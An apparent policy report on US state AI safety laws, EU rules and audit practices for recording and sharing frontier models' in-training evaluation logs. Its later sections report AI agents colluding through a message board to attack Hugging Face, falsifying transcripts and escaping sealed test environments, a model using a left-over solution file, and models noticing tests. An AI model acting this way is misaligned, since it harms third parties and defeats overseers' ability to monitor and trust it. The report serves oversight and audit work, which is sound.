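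The amended Act is stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, while SB 53 lets California's office do this only with incident reports and reports from employees. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

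The New York office can also make rules, and the Act allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could probably use this power to require that quarterly summaries list the checkpoints a company tested and their scores. Restoring the old duty to keep test records would be riskier, because a developer would argue in court that the legislature had removed that duty on purpose.

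### Illinois and its yearly auditor

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require an annual independent audit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the audit, start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

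Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats most of the duties in California's law, including the framework, the transparency report, the quarterly summaries and the five-year rule for redactions. It also requires the assessment summaries in the transparency report to be machine-readable, which would let outsiders collect and compare them across releases.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with all these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. If the framework schedules in-training tests, the auditor needs some record that they took place. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which should include the evaluation log. This is the strongest claim to the log that any of the three laws gives an outsider.

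The developer has no duty to keep the log until the auditor arrives. Audits are annual, and a training run can begin and end between two of them. An auditor who comes in early 2029 to check a run from the spring of 2028 might find a spreadsheet of scores and no transcripts, and the company would not have broken any retention rule. The auditor could still disclose the gap in the audit report, which must describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed. A careful auditor would also hesitate to certify from scores alone that the company had kept to its schedule.

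The audit checks the company against the framework it wrote for itself, so if that framework has no testing schedule, the auditor can ask how the company assessed its thresholds but can't report a missed test.

Developers may also require the auditor to read the material on their premises and may limit note-taking and copying. These restrictions are reasonable for transcripts about weapons, but they leave the evidence for the audit's conclusions with the company under audit. Someone who doubted the conclusions two years later would have to rely on whatever records the company still had.

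The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The law gives the state no right to an unredacted copy, but it exempts any the state possesses from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected that the state might obtain one.

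The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. Fines are the same as in New York, and a company can be fined just for failing to have an audit.

California differs in setting standards for AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The criteria concern an AI system or model "in operation", which hardly describes a checkpoint in the middle of training. AB 1405, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 might help indirectly with evaluation logs, because the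 agency must consider poor documentation as a reason to withdraw a designation, which would give designated auditors a reason to keep good records of their own.

### What developers commit to

All three states can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so small differences in wording have legal consequences. If a policy promises testing during training but sets no interval, like the one that received a zero for frequency, an Attorney General has almost nothing to enforce.

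Commitments on outside testing are just as loose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the three best-known policies. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy says that capability and alignment evaluations will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for independent third-party evaluation "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes external evaluations "as appropriate". To prove a violation, a state would have to show that an outside test of a particular checkpoint was appropriate or feasible and that the company skipped it, and companies can nearly always find a reason why it wasn't.

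The laws may even encourage developers to make vague promises. A developer that promises a test every two weeks risks a $1 million fine if it misses one, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising regular testing instead, which doesn't carry that risk.

Some provisions have the opposite effect. All three states require a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public could therefore learn that a company with a fixed schedule had halved its testing partway through a run. Under the EU Code, only the AI Office receives the full changelog. New York's requirement for detail may help if the state's new office takes it seriously. The Illinois auditor can recommend improvements when it finds a material deviation.

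If Anthropic, Google or OpenAI also used in California the Framework it wrote for the EU Code, the Framework's trigger points would become promises that California could enforce. A company can avoid this by writing separate Frameworks for the EU and California. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so state law is the main outside pressure on it to document how it tests its models.

Some developers do more than state law requires. Anthropic, for instance, weighs the trend across several snapshots. The state laws require only summaries of assessments and their results, so publishing results mostly for the final snapshot is enough, and no state could make Anthropic publish the trend under the current texts.

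OpenAI has to evaluate models before release to apply its rule on models that reach the Critical level during development. If its policy also serves as its framework under SB 53, continuing to train a Critical-level model without the required safeguards would violate that law.

Outsiders sometimes test unfinished models. According to Charnock and colleagues, third-party evaluations have mostly consisted of testing checkpoints through an API, which lets testers send prompts to a model without receiving its weights. The checkpoints have included pre-release versions, helpful-only variants and some of the companies' strongest internal models. Even a few such tests are valuable if the tester keeps its own transcripts, because the developer can't edit them. But the developer decides which checkpoints to share, and none of the three laws requires the tester to keep anything. The heads of Anthropic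 and OpenAI have since promised evaluators much wider access.

It is harder to find out which records developers keep. If Anthropic had deleted the records of its past evaluation runs the week before it searched them for break-ins, it probably would not have broken any of the three state laws.

| Law or policy | Testing during training | Records to keep | Who may see them | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
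| SB 53 (California) | No fixed duty; framework must cover review before extensive internal use or release | Full text of redacted documents, five years | Public: summaries at release. State emergency office: quarterly summaries on internal use | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 (never took effect) | Testing procedure described in detail | Test records good enough to repeat the procedure, deployment plus five years | Attorney General: unredacted safety protocol | Higher than in the amended Act |
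| RAISE Act as amended (New York, from 2027) | As in California, described "in detail" | Full text of redacted documents, five years | Public: summaries at release. State office: quarterly summaries, which it may share with other government bodies | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As in California | Full text of redacted documents, five years; audit report, deployment plus five years | As in California, plus a yearly auditor with access to necessary materials. State: redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million |
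| Developers' own policies | Typically promised, sometimes without an interval | Left to the developer | Outside testers, "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible" | State fines, if the promise is in the published framework |

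## What each log entry must contain

The EU Code requires a description of each evaluation, but neither it nor the US state laws list the fields of a log entry. Public bodies have published voluntary advice instead. NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. In July, nine countries and the European Union built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They wrote it for outside testers, but most of its advice on records suits developers too.

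### One entry out of 240

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations and saves 60 checkpoints at equal intervals. It runs four automated evaluations on each checkpoint: a set of hacking tasks, a virology exam, a chemistry exam and a set of AI research tasks. The schedule has 60 × 4 = 240 entries.

If the company numbers the entries in order, the hacking test on checkpoint 33 is entry 129. A good version of that entry, with all values invented, might look like this.

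| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Entry | 129 of 240: hacking tasks, checkpoint 33 |
| Hash of the weights | 9f2c…e41b (shortened) |
| Position in training | Step 330,000 of 600,000; 1.65 × 10²⁶ operations so far; reinforcement learning, main branch |
| How the model ran | Full numerical precision; misuse filters off |
| Test set | Version 2.1.0; 40 tasks, five attempts at each |
| Harness | Code version 4e7a1c, no unrecorded edits; command line, no internet; limit of 300 steps and six hours per attempt; model keeps its earlier reasoning |
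| Elicitation | Nine prompts tried on 155 other tasks; the best one used here; the other eight on file with reasons |
| Random seeds | 200, one per attempt |
| Transcripts | 200 from the model, including its hidden reasoning; 200 from the reviewing model |
| Scoring code | Version 77b0d2; a program checks for a secret string, then another model looks for shortcuts |
| Alert level | 38%, set before training began |
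| Raw score | 78 of 200 (39%) |
| Final score | 72 of 200 (36%); on 15 March an engineer removed six successes in which the model had found a solution file left on the machine |
| Start and end | 14 March 2026, 09:12, to 15 March, 03:47 (UTC) |
| Other runs on this checkpoint | One aborted after 31 attempts when a machine crashed; one debugging run on five tasks; both on file |
| Action | Head of safety read both scores on 16 March and ordered a full hacking evaluation before checkpoint 36; training continued |

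### The checkpoint

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file changes. Without a hash in the log entry, "checkpoint 33" is only a name, which the company could later attach to a different file.

The entry also needs to show how the company ran the model. Operators often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory, and they may limit how much text the model can take in. The International Network warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on who runs it and how. A hash of the original file would not reveal that the company had tested a rounded copy.

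The training step and the computation used so far show where a score belongs on the curve and whether the company tested at its trigger points. The computation figure also shows whether the model has passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the US state laws. In the example, each checkpoint adds 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so checkpoint 20 is exactly at the threshold and checkpoint 21 is the first above it. An outsider would need the computation figures to work out that, on a literal reading of the laws, 160 of the 240 entries concern a frontier model.

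### The harness and the test set

The same model weights can get very different scores with different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules they have to discover, and the score depends partly on how few moves they need compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

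With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
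|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning setting moved the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by about three with the Provider Adapter. Someone who knew the reasoning setting but not the harness would have little idea what a score meant.

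Many news reports made this mistake when the results came out. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, they compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW says its own launch coverage did the same. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

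An entry also needs to identify the version of the test set. Sol's headline score, for example, was 7.8%, but it scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. The choice of games probably explains the gap. The International Network recommends version numbers that distinguish major redesigns from bug fixes, so that readers can tell which changes are likely to affect the score.

A company wants a high score on a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, so it has a strong reason to find a harness fault that makes its model forget. The same fault could go unnoticed for much longer on a hacking test, where a low score lets the company continue without further safeguards. If the company in the example changed its harness after checkpoint 30, its hacking scores might jump at checkpoint 31. Without the harness field, an outsider would conclude that the model had suddenly learned to hack.

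### Elicitation and random seeds

The entry should record the settings testers tried and discarded as well as their final choice, so that an outsider can judge how hard they tried to get a high score. The International Network recommends recording what testers changed each time, why, and how it affected the result.

It also recommends tuning prompts on tasks that don't count towards the final score, and calls not doing this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its rule of thumb is a handful of tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. In the example, the company divided its 200 tasks into 5, 155 and 40. If it had tuned its prompts on the final 40, the score could have overstated the model's general skill. Overstating skill is the safer error when testing for dangerous capabilities, but it makes the trend across checkpoints harder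 to trust.

With the random seeds, another tester can repeat the same random choices, such as the order of the tasks, but won't necessarily get the same answers. Even at "temperature zero", a setting meant to remove chance from the model's choice of words, outputs can vary because of how the provider's computers group requests. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) adds in *NovaFabric*, a technical report on a recorder for AI agents, that providers change their models, so running a test again is a new experiment. A developer that has kept the weights and harness can come much closer to the original, but still may not be able to recreate a lost transcript word for word.

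### Transcripts and scores

Outside testers can't always record everything. ARC Prize, for example, could not see the hidden reasoning that Astra carried between requests. The developer controls the model and can store that reasoning, so its transcripts could be more complete than any outside tester's. Auditors therefore have good reason to ask for them even when independent results exist.

If another model does the grading, the entry should include its transcripts too. The International Network recommends keeping the logs of both the tested model and the judge. An auditor who has only the verdicts can't tell whether the judge misread an answer. The entry should also include the scoring code, because without it an auditor can't tell whether a jump in scores between two checkpoints came from the model or from a change in grading.

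The entry needs both the raw and the final score because corrections involve judgement. NIST describes a method in which reviewing models read each transcript and can add an "unintended solution" flag beside the original score when cheating led directly to a success. In the example, the engineer's correction lowered the score from 39% to 36%, below the company's alert level of 38%. She may have been right to remove the six successes, since those tasks were meant to test something else. But a model that searches a computer for useful files has shown some skill at hacking, so an auditor should be able to disagree with her.

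### Repeated runs, dates and decisions

A company could also get a score below the alert level by repeating the test and logging only the lowest result. Suppose the alert level and the model's true success rate are both 38%. About half of all runs will then score below the level by chance, so the chance that at least one of five runs does is about 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. An entry with only the lowest score could be accurate in every detail and still mislead, so the log has to include every run.

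Crashed runs and debugging runs also leave files, so the folder will normally hold more than 240 files. The International Network recommends labelling each run with its purpose, such as debugging or final testing, and its relationship to other runs. An outsider can then match each scheduled entry to its final run and ask about any runs left over.

The start and end times show whether the developer had a result before it made a decision. A developer that kept its 60 checkpoints could skip the tests during training and run all 240 of them the week before an audit. The scores might be correct, but nobody would have seen them in time to affect the run. Dates can be forged, so they need the same protection as the rest of the log.

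The company's decision is the easiest field to leave out because the testing software can't fill it in. After an incident, a regulator will want to know who saw the 39% result and what they did. A name, a date and two sentences are enough. If the company decided to do nothing, the entry should include that decision and the reason for it.

### What existing formats and standards cover

The testing framework Inspect stores most of the technical fields. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists its current fields, which include the task version, the questions used, the software versions and the limits on time, tokens and cost. Inspect also stores the exact version of the test code and a flag for uncommitted changes. The flag is needed because the version number doesn't identify the code if someone edited it afterwards. If an operator changes a setting during a test, the log records who changed it, when,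 and the new value. It also records any request that fell back to a different model.

The evaluation software Inspect identifies the tested model by name and has no dedicated field for a hash of the weights, the training step or the computing power used so far. This is understandable, since many of its users test finished models over the internet and don't know these facts. A developer can record them in a free-form field for extra information, but Inspect gives no warning if they are missing.

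According to UK AISI, when someone retries a failed test, Inspect reuses completed attempts from the original run where it can. This saves money, but one log can then contain attempts from two occasions, so an auditor should check the time of each attempt, which Inspect also stores.

Other formats have looser rules. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format*, which describes the files its testing software produces, makes the run's identifier and configuration optional. A file can therefore follow the format and report a score without recording how the score was produced.

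STREAM is a checklist for the report a company publishes when it releases a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Version 1 covers question-and-answer and similar tests of chemical and biological skills, and has 28 criteria, each worth up to one point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist.

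Because STREAM concerns public reports, it doesn't cover much of what an auditor needs. None of its 28 criteria is about the training step, random seeds or aborted runs, and it requires only one example question and answer per test. It covers interpretation, which the software formats mostly leave out. A company gets full marks only if it explains which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent and whether it chose those scores before the test. The alert level in entry 129 comes from this idea, and log formats would improve if they had a standard field for it. Other criteria cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreements among them.

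| Field | Inspect log | STREAM version 1 | International Network guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model | Name only | Exact version | Version and provider |
| Training step and computing power | No field | Not covered | Not covered |
| Test set | Version and questions used | Number and type of questions | Version |
| Harness and settings | Detailed, with code version | Elicitation methods and safeguards | Detailed, with code version |
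| Discarded settings | Only if someone keeps the logs of those runs | Not covered | Yes, with reasons |
| Transcripts | All, by default | One example per test | All, including the judge's |
| Corrected scores | Old and new value, editor and reason | Not covered | Problems found and fixes |
| Aborted and repeated runs | Separate files | Number of runs | Purpose of each run |
| Alert level set in advance | No field | Yes | Not covered, though it recommends planning the tests in advance |
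| Decision after the test | No field | Conclusions and disagreements | Not covered |

Actual reporting is less complete than any of these would allow. *Evaluation Cards*, a project to make published results comparable, covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models and finds systematic gaps. Leaderboards, company blogs and model reports use incompatible formats and leave out fields that readers need to interpret the scores.

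### Keeping everything or keeping summaries

The cheapest log is a spreadsheet of 240 scores, and a company has three plausible reasons to keep little more than that.

The most common reason is storage. The software sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so storing it in full each time would make the logs of long tasks very large. If each step adds one message, an attempt of 300 steps would take up 1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150 messages' worth of space instead of 300. Recent versions of Inspect store each repeated message once and compress the result. According to UK AISI, this made the logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller, and those of longer tasks shrank even more.

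A single log can still reach several gigabytes. At five gigabytes each, the 240 entries would need 1.2 terabytes, about as much as a cheap hard drive holds, so storage is a weak reason to delete transcripts. One checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up two terabytes, and the company in the example has saved 60 of them. Because storage is a much better reason to delete checkpoints, an entry has to be useful even after the weights are gone.

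Hazardous content is a more serious concern. The 72 successful attempts in entry 129 are worked examples of breaking into computers, and a transcript from the virology exam might help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Companies can also black out parts of an example question if readers can still see how hard the question is. With either method, the company can keep the original material.

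Almost every field in a log entry raises concerns about trade secrets. Transcripts reveal the model's hidden reasoning and the company's best prompts, while the training step and computing figures show competitors how far a run has progressed and roughly what it cost. A company can reasonably keep entries private for these reasons, and McCaslin and colleagues avoided criteria that would force companies to reveal proprietary methods. But trade secrecy is a poor reason not to record the entries at all, because the company's own archive is no more exposed than the model weights stored beside it.

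A summary also covers only the questions its author thought of. When Anthropic searched its old evaluation runs for break-ins, a spreadsheet of scores would have been useless because nobody would have included a column for break-ins.

A company that intends to keep everything can still have gaps in its logs. By default, Inspect saves the conversation but only the first few raw requests to each model and their replies, plus any that fail. The recorder that Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes normally lets an agent continue when the recording software fails, which makes sense for a business that has to keep running. For a capability evaluation, it is better to treat a test with an incomplete record as a failed run and repeat it, keeping both files.

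Companies can keep the full entry and give most readers a short version. Inspect already divides its files so that software can read the settings and overall scores without loading the transcripts. An auditor could go through all 240 short versions in a day or two, pick out the odd results, and ask for the full transcripts of those and of a random sample of the rest.

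## How outsiders get to see the logs

A company can keep a complete log and still show outsiders almost nothing. The invented log in the previous section has 240 entries. If the hacking test on each of the 60 checkpoints consisted of 200 attempts, as in entry 129, those tests alone produced 12,000 transcripts. The company could give an outsider a summary of this material, a sample of the transcripts, remote access to read the files, a few days in its offices, or a permanent place there.

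### From a summary to a permanent desk

Regulators mostly get summaries. Signatories of the EU Code must describe their evaluations to the AI Office when it asks, and state offices in the US receive summaries of assessments of internal use. A summary of the invented hacking tests might list 60 final scores, including 36% for checkpoint 33, but leave out the raw score of 39% that crossed the company's alert level, so its reader wouldn't know to ask about it. The AI Office could learn more by asking a precise question, such as which scores staff had changed after a test. The company would then have to disclose the correction or risk a fine for a misleading answer.

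A sample of transcripts lets the reader check how the company interpreted its results. In entry 129, an engineer removed six successes in which the model had used a solution file it found on the machine. A random sample of five of the 200 transcripts would have about a 14% chance of including at least one of those six, and a sample of 50 would have about an 83% chance.

With remote read access, an auditor can open any file in the log through an account on the company's systems, usually without permission to copy it. Because she chooses what to read, she can notice a jump in the score between checkpoints 30 and 31, compare the two harness versions and check the transcripts for the effects of any difference, all in one afternoon. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that remote access often means sending credentials over the internet, and that an attacker may steal them. This is a serious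 risk when the logs contain successful hacking attempts and virology answers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company issue auditors monitored computers.

Outside testers already get remote access to some checkpoints, but a checkpoint doesn't include the log of its evaluations. Testers can run new tests. If checkpoint 33 scored 55% in their tests and lower in the company's tests on the same tasks, the company's elicitation was probably weak. But new tests can't show what the company knew in March, and they can cover only the checkpoints that the company has kept.

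On the company's premises, an auditor can read material the company would never send over the internet and talk to the people who produced it. She could ask the engineer why those six successes didn't count, and whether anyone disagreed. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the auditors can't see.

Continuous access lets an auditor act on what she reads. If she sees entry 129 on 16 March, she can ask why training is continuing, whereas an auditor who arrives in June can only read the reason on file. A permanent auditor also makes it much harder for a company to skip tests and then run them the week before an inspection.

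### Four levels of assurance

An audit based on a summary of the log deserves less trust than one based on the whole log, and readers need a way to tell which kind they are reading. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be and which errors the audit could have missed. The levels apply to audits of a company's safety and security as a whole, so in-training evaluations are only part of what the auditor would examine.

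| Level | Length and rough cost | Access that bears on in-training tests | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several checkpoints to test through an API; written statements about training | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
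| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff interviews | Cherry-picked results; careless practice | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detailed logs; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring |
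| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company's systems; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor may never open the evaluation log. In the invented run described earlier, the five checkpoints scored 10, 14, 41, 44 and 23 percent. If the company gave the auditor only the first and last checkpoints, she would see a modest rise from 10 to 23 percent and have no reason to ask about the three in between.

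At AAL-2, the auditor reads samples of the log and repeats some of the company's tests. This is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to expose cherry-picked results. To repeat entry 129, the auditor would need the weights of checkpoint 33, the tasks and the harness, so she can't repeat tests on any checkpoint the company has deleted. A random sample of 24 entries out of 240 has only a one in ten chance of including any particular entry, so she should also add every entry that looks odd.

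AAL-3 would let the auditor follow the company's training decisions as they happened, without relying on the company's own list of tests. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare this level with the checks countries use to enforce arms control treaties.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that auditors could already work at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) and could reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. It judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible in 2027 at the earliest. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Both levels can catch mistakes, but neither is likely to catch fraud. A clean AAL-1 report on a training run therefore supports only the claim that the checkpoints the auditor received did not show the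 capability in question under the tests she ran.

The yearly audit in Illinois could reach AAL-2, since the auditor is allowed to see all reasonably necessary materials. An auditor with only a week and a small fee would not get close to that level.

### Embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues (September 2026) favour "embedded assessments" as a way of getting deep access. Independent evaluators get much the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The evaluator found several flaws that Anthropic hadn't known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than a day. The pilot did not cover evaluation logs.

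Future assessments could include a developer's evaluation records across training checkpoints, which Charnock and colleagues list among the material evaluators might review. They are mainly interested in bad tendencies, such as deceiving the developer, that grow during training and then abruptly seem to vanish. They cite OpenAI's o3 model, which wrote that it might be in a test in 2% of cases at first and in over 20% after further reinforcement learning. A model may later learn to hide such thoughts or phrase them innocently, and testing only the final version would then miss them. The same records would also include the 44 percent in the invented run, a dangerous skill that refusal training later masked.

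Outside evaluators could also test the checkpoints directly. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with a less demanding arrangement, in which the outsiders write the tests and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints. The tests could run during training without delaying it. The developer would still see the questions and produce the scores, so the outsiders would have to trust it to handle both honestly.

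Before any assessment starts, the two sides have to settle seven questions. The middle column gives the paper's recommendations, and the last column applies them to in-training evaluations.

| Question | Recommendation of Charnock and colleagues | Effect on access to in-training evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the security limits on those agents, and model alignment | Records of a model's tendencies fall under alignment; the agreement should name hacking and weapons tests expressly |
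| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the access that employees in similar roles have | They can read an entry, inspect the harness and question the engineer who corrected the score |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | They see entries as the company writes them |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with closer inquiries after serious incidents or major changes | A score above an alert level could prompt a closer inquiry |
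| On what terms? | Agreed beforehand, covering access, security, independence and legal protection | They have a written right to see entries and a procedure for requesting more |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions by the developer | The public could learn that tests were missing without seeing a transcript |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body | News of an ignored alert reaches someone who can stop the training run |

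Until continuous assessment is feasible, the timing of visits matters a great deal. Companies can prepare for a visit that comes every three months. If they choose when to invite evaluators, they may do so mostly when they expect good news. Charnock and colleagues also consider unannounced visits, which are normal in food hygiene and nuclear inspection. Such visits suit evaluation logs fairly well, because a company can quickly open a log it has kept up to date, though arranging security clearance and computers for the visitors would take longer.

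### Six days at OpenAI

Two reviews in 2026 show what people can learn from stored evaluation runs. The first concerned the attack on Hugging Face in July. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack after finding a way to exchange messages during a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI then let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, work on site for six days over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

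The outside investigators couldn't question the model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for data and speak to staff, and they interviewed nine researchers in some depth. Almost everything else they learned came from two sets of stored records, about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the agents' message board.

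At first the investigators had far less material. During their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 280 transcripts its staff had found by searching for signs of a break-in. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

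For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every transcript that mentioned the message board and found 1,196. The investigators repeated their check on this larger set. They traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that sent them and six more to an agent. They estimated that they now had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The rest was missing mainly because some agents' computers had reset and wiped part of the record, and some transcripts ended too early.

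Wijk and colleagues could measure these gaps only because the message board was a separate record from the transcripts. Without it, they would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of how complete the first set was. That set lacked about two-thirds of the activity, even though it came from a reasonable search by people who seem to have been helpful.

The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps in the time available, so the investigators estimated them from clues such as an agent checking the clock. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, on a small scale as far as they could tell.

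The three investigators couldn't read all the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a malicious change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that it was malicious.

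The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they expect that other errors remain and couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. They ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour across all the transcripts but didn't have time to read much of the output from several of the searches. They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but nobody could have finished the job by hand in the time they had. OpenAI provided free computing that would have cost about $400,000.

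OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, apart from cases they marked in the text. OpenAI limited verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, which someone studying in-training evaluations would most like to know.

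OpenAI chose the dates under review, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, although OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been using such message boards during training since May. The transcripts could not have shown how it arose anyway, because nearly all came from a single week of tests on two models rather than from a series of checkpoints.

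### Anthropic's search of its own runs

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own archive for runs in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic wrote in its post that the search covered 141,006 runs. All three break-ins it found involved a test environment run by Irregular, an outside firm that supplies evaluations to Anthropic. CyberScoop counts six runs across the three incidents.

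Anthropic later found a fourth incident. To publish quickly, it had given the search to an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic says it found these transcripts in August while gathering others to share with METR. They contained the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model went on sale the following month.

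The July figure of three seems to have been an honest mistake, and preparing the archive for an outside reader exposed it. That is a good argument for outside access, because preparing for it can improve a company's knowledge of its own records before the outsider reads them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives a count about 3,400 times the July total, so it probably covers a far wider range of activity than cyber evaluations.

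The January incident shows why runs from unfinished models are worth keeping. But Anthropic was searching many runs for one kind of event, not comparing successive checkpoints of one model. No outsider is known to have reviewed a checkpoint-by-checkpoint log in full.

### Trade secrets

Companies object that logs contain trade secrets, and they do, but EU law already protects secrets shared with regulators. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential business information, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, must store it securely and must delete it once they no longer need it. Articles 53 and 55 apply the same protection to the documentation that model providers hand over. A company therefore can't refuse to give the AI Office a transcript merely because it contains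 a trade secret.

If the AI Office obtains several hundred evaluation transcripts, settles its question and deletes them as required, the developer may again hold the only copy. An investigator with a new question two years later would depend on what the developer had kept.

Article 78 doesn't cover evaluators invited by a company, so they need a contract. Charnock and colleagues list the usual protections, such as company computers, supervised rooms, limits on copying and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. Similar rules have applied for years in some American patent cases, where the other side's experts read a company's source code on secured computers at a lawyer's office. The experts can't take copies away, and someone logs every inspection.

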